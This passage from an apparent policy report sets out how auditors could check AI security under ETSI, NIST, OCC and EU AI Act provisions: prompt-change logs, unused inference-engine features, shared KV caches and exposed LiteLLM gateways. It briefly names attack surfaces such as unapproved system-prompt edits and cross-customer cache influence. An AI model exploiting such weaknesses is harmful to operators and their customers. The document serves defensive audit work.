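ETSI also requires operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, and recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. For a feature store, a proper test would restore an old definition and recompute the stored values from the payment log. The auditor should ask how long the last test took and whether the recomputed values matched.

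The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examining banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). The framework covers fraud detection, among other uses, and has sections on data governance, cybersecurity, outside vendors, testing and auditability. An examiner could reasonably ask for the same evidence under these headings.

For the loan model, Article 15 will require measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The bank would need a written assessment that considers tampering with the online store and explains why the protections against it are sufficient. An assessment that covered only the training data and the model file would leave out the stored values used to decide each application.

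### Evidence for a shared chatbot service

ETSI's provisions fit a chatbot better than a feature store, partly because the standard mentions system prompts. It recommends an audit log of changes to these prompts, and a separate provision requires developers to keep an audit trail of the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts. A company that claimed to follow the standard would therefore struggle to justify having no record of prompt edits.

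A log would have shown who added the line to Grok's prompt in February 2025, but it would not have stopped the edit. The standard does not explicitly require a second person to approve changes. NIST's list of possible controls comes closer, since it includes "configuration change control" and "access restrictions for change". The auditor could ask for the last ten prompt versions, the name of each one's approver, and proof that an engineer's ordinary account cannot edit the live prompt.

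Another ETSI provision requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need. Its example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. The same reasoning applies to the SGLang features that a text chatbot doesn't use, several of which contained flaws.

Inference engines also count as external components, so the operator has to assess their risks before using them. If a component is poorly secured, the operator has to justify the choice in writing, add other protections and share the documentation with users. A provider that kept running an engine with a known, unpatched code-execution flaw would arguably have to tell its customers. Few companies would want to do that, which may give them a reason to switch off the affected feature.

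| Provision | What the operator does | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI: record changes to prompts | Logs the old text, new text, author and time | The log, compared with the prompt now in use |
| ETSI: manage unneeded functions | Disables or removes unused features and routes | A scan from another machine showing which ports and routes respond |
| ETSI: authenticate assets and control versions | Records the approved hashes of the engine, weights and template | Hashes recomputed on a running server chosen by the auditor |
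| NIST candidate: accept only trusted sources and approved formats | Authenticates internal messages and replaces pickle | A rejected test message from a machine without credentials |
| NIST candidate: isolate processes | Separates tasks such as video decoding from the engine | The permissions of each running process |

Process isolation doesn't protect a shared KV cache, because one engine process may serve every customer. SC-04, a control in NIST's general catalogue, fits better because it requires organisations to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. It is one of the ordinary controls that the overlays assume are already in place. An attacker's text that influences another customer's answer is also an unintended transfer, although people usually read SC-04 as a rule about confidentiality.

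The auditor can test this with two accounts that belong to different customers. The first sends a long, unusual document, and the second sends the same document a minute later. If the engine's statistics show a cache hit for the second account, the two customers share cached state. The operator would then have to show that the engine reuses cached state only for identical prefixes and that its hashes resist deliberate collisions.

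NIST plans a separate overlay for generative AI, which should cover chatbots more directly, but has not published a draft. The existing outline concerns predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants.

### Criticism and compliance

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 of the Act. It also notes that earlier work had paid little attention to the Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

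The word "appropriate" is hard to apply in practice because Article 15 doesn't specify how quickly an operator must detect an altered prompt, or whether it must sign feature values. Technical standards should supply these details, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council cite this delay and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons compliance has been harder than expected. Until the standards arrive, a bank and its auditor could disagree about whether an unsigned online feature store complies.

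The ETSI standard is more specific, but it requires operators to "evaluate" their access control frameworks and identify suitable measures, which a company might try to satisfy with just a memo. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, and auditors can ask for test results as well as policies.

National adoption of the ETSI standard doesn't show how many companies follow it. Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways gives some indirect evidence about basic practice. Nearly a tenth of the gateways had no effective key, so their operators had neglected access control, which all three voluntary texts recommend. The scan can't show how many of the others had separate identities, useful logs or a tested recovery plan, because an outsider can't see these.
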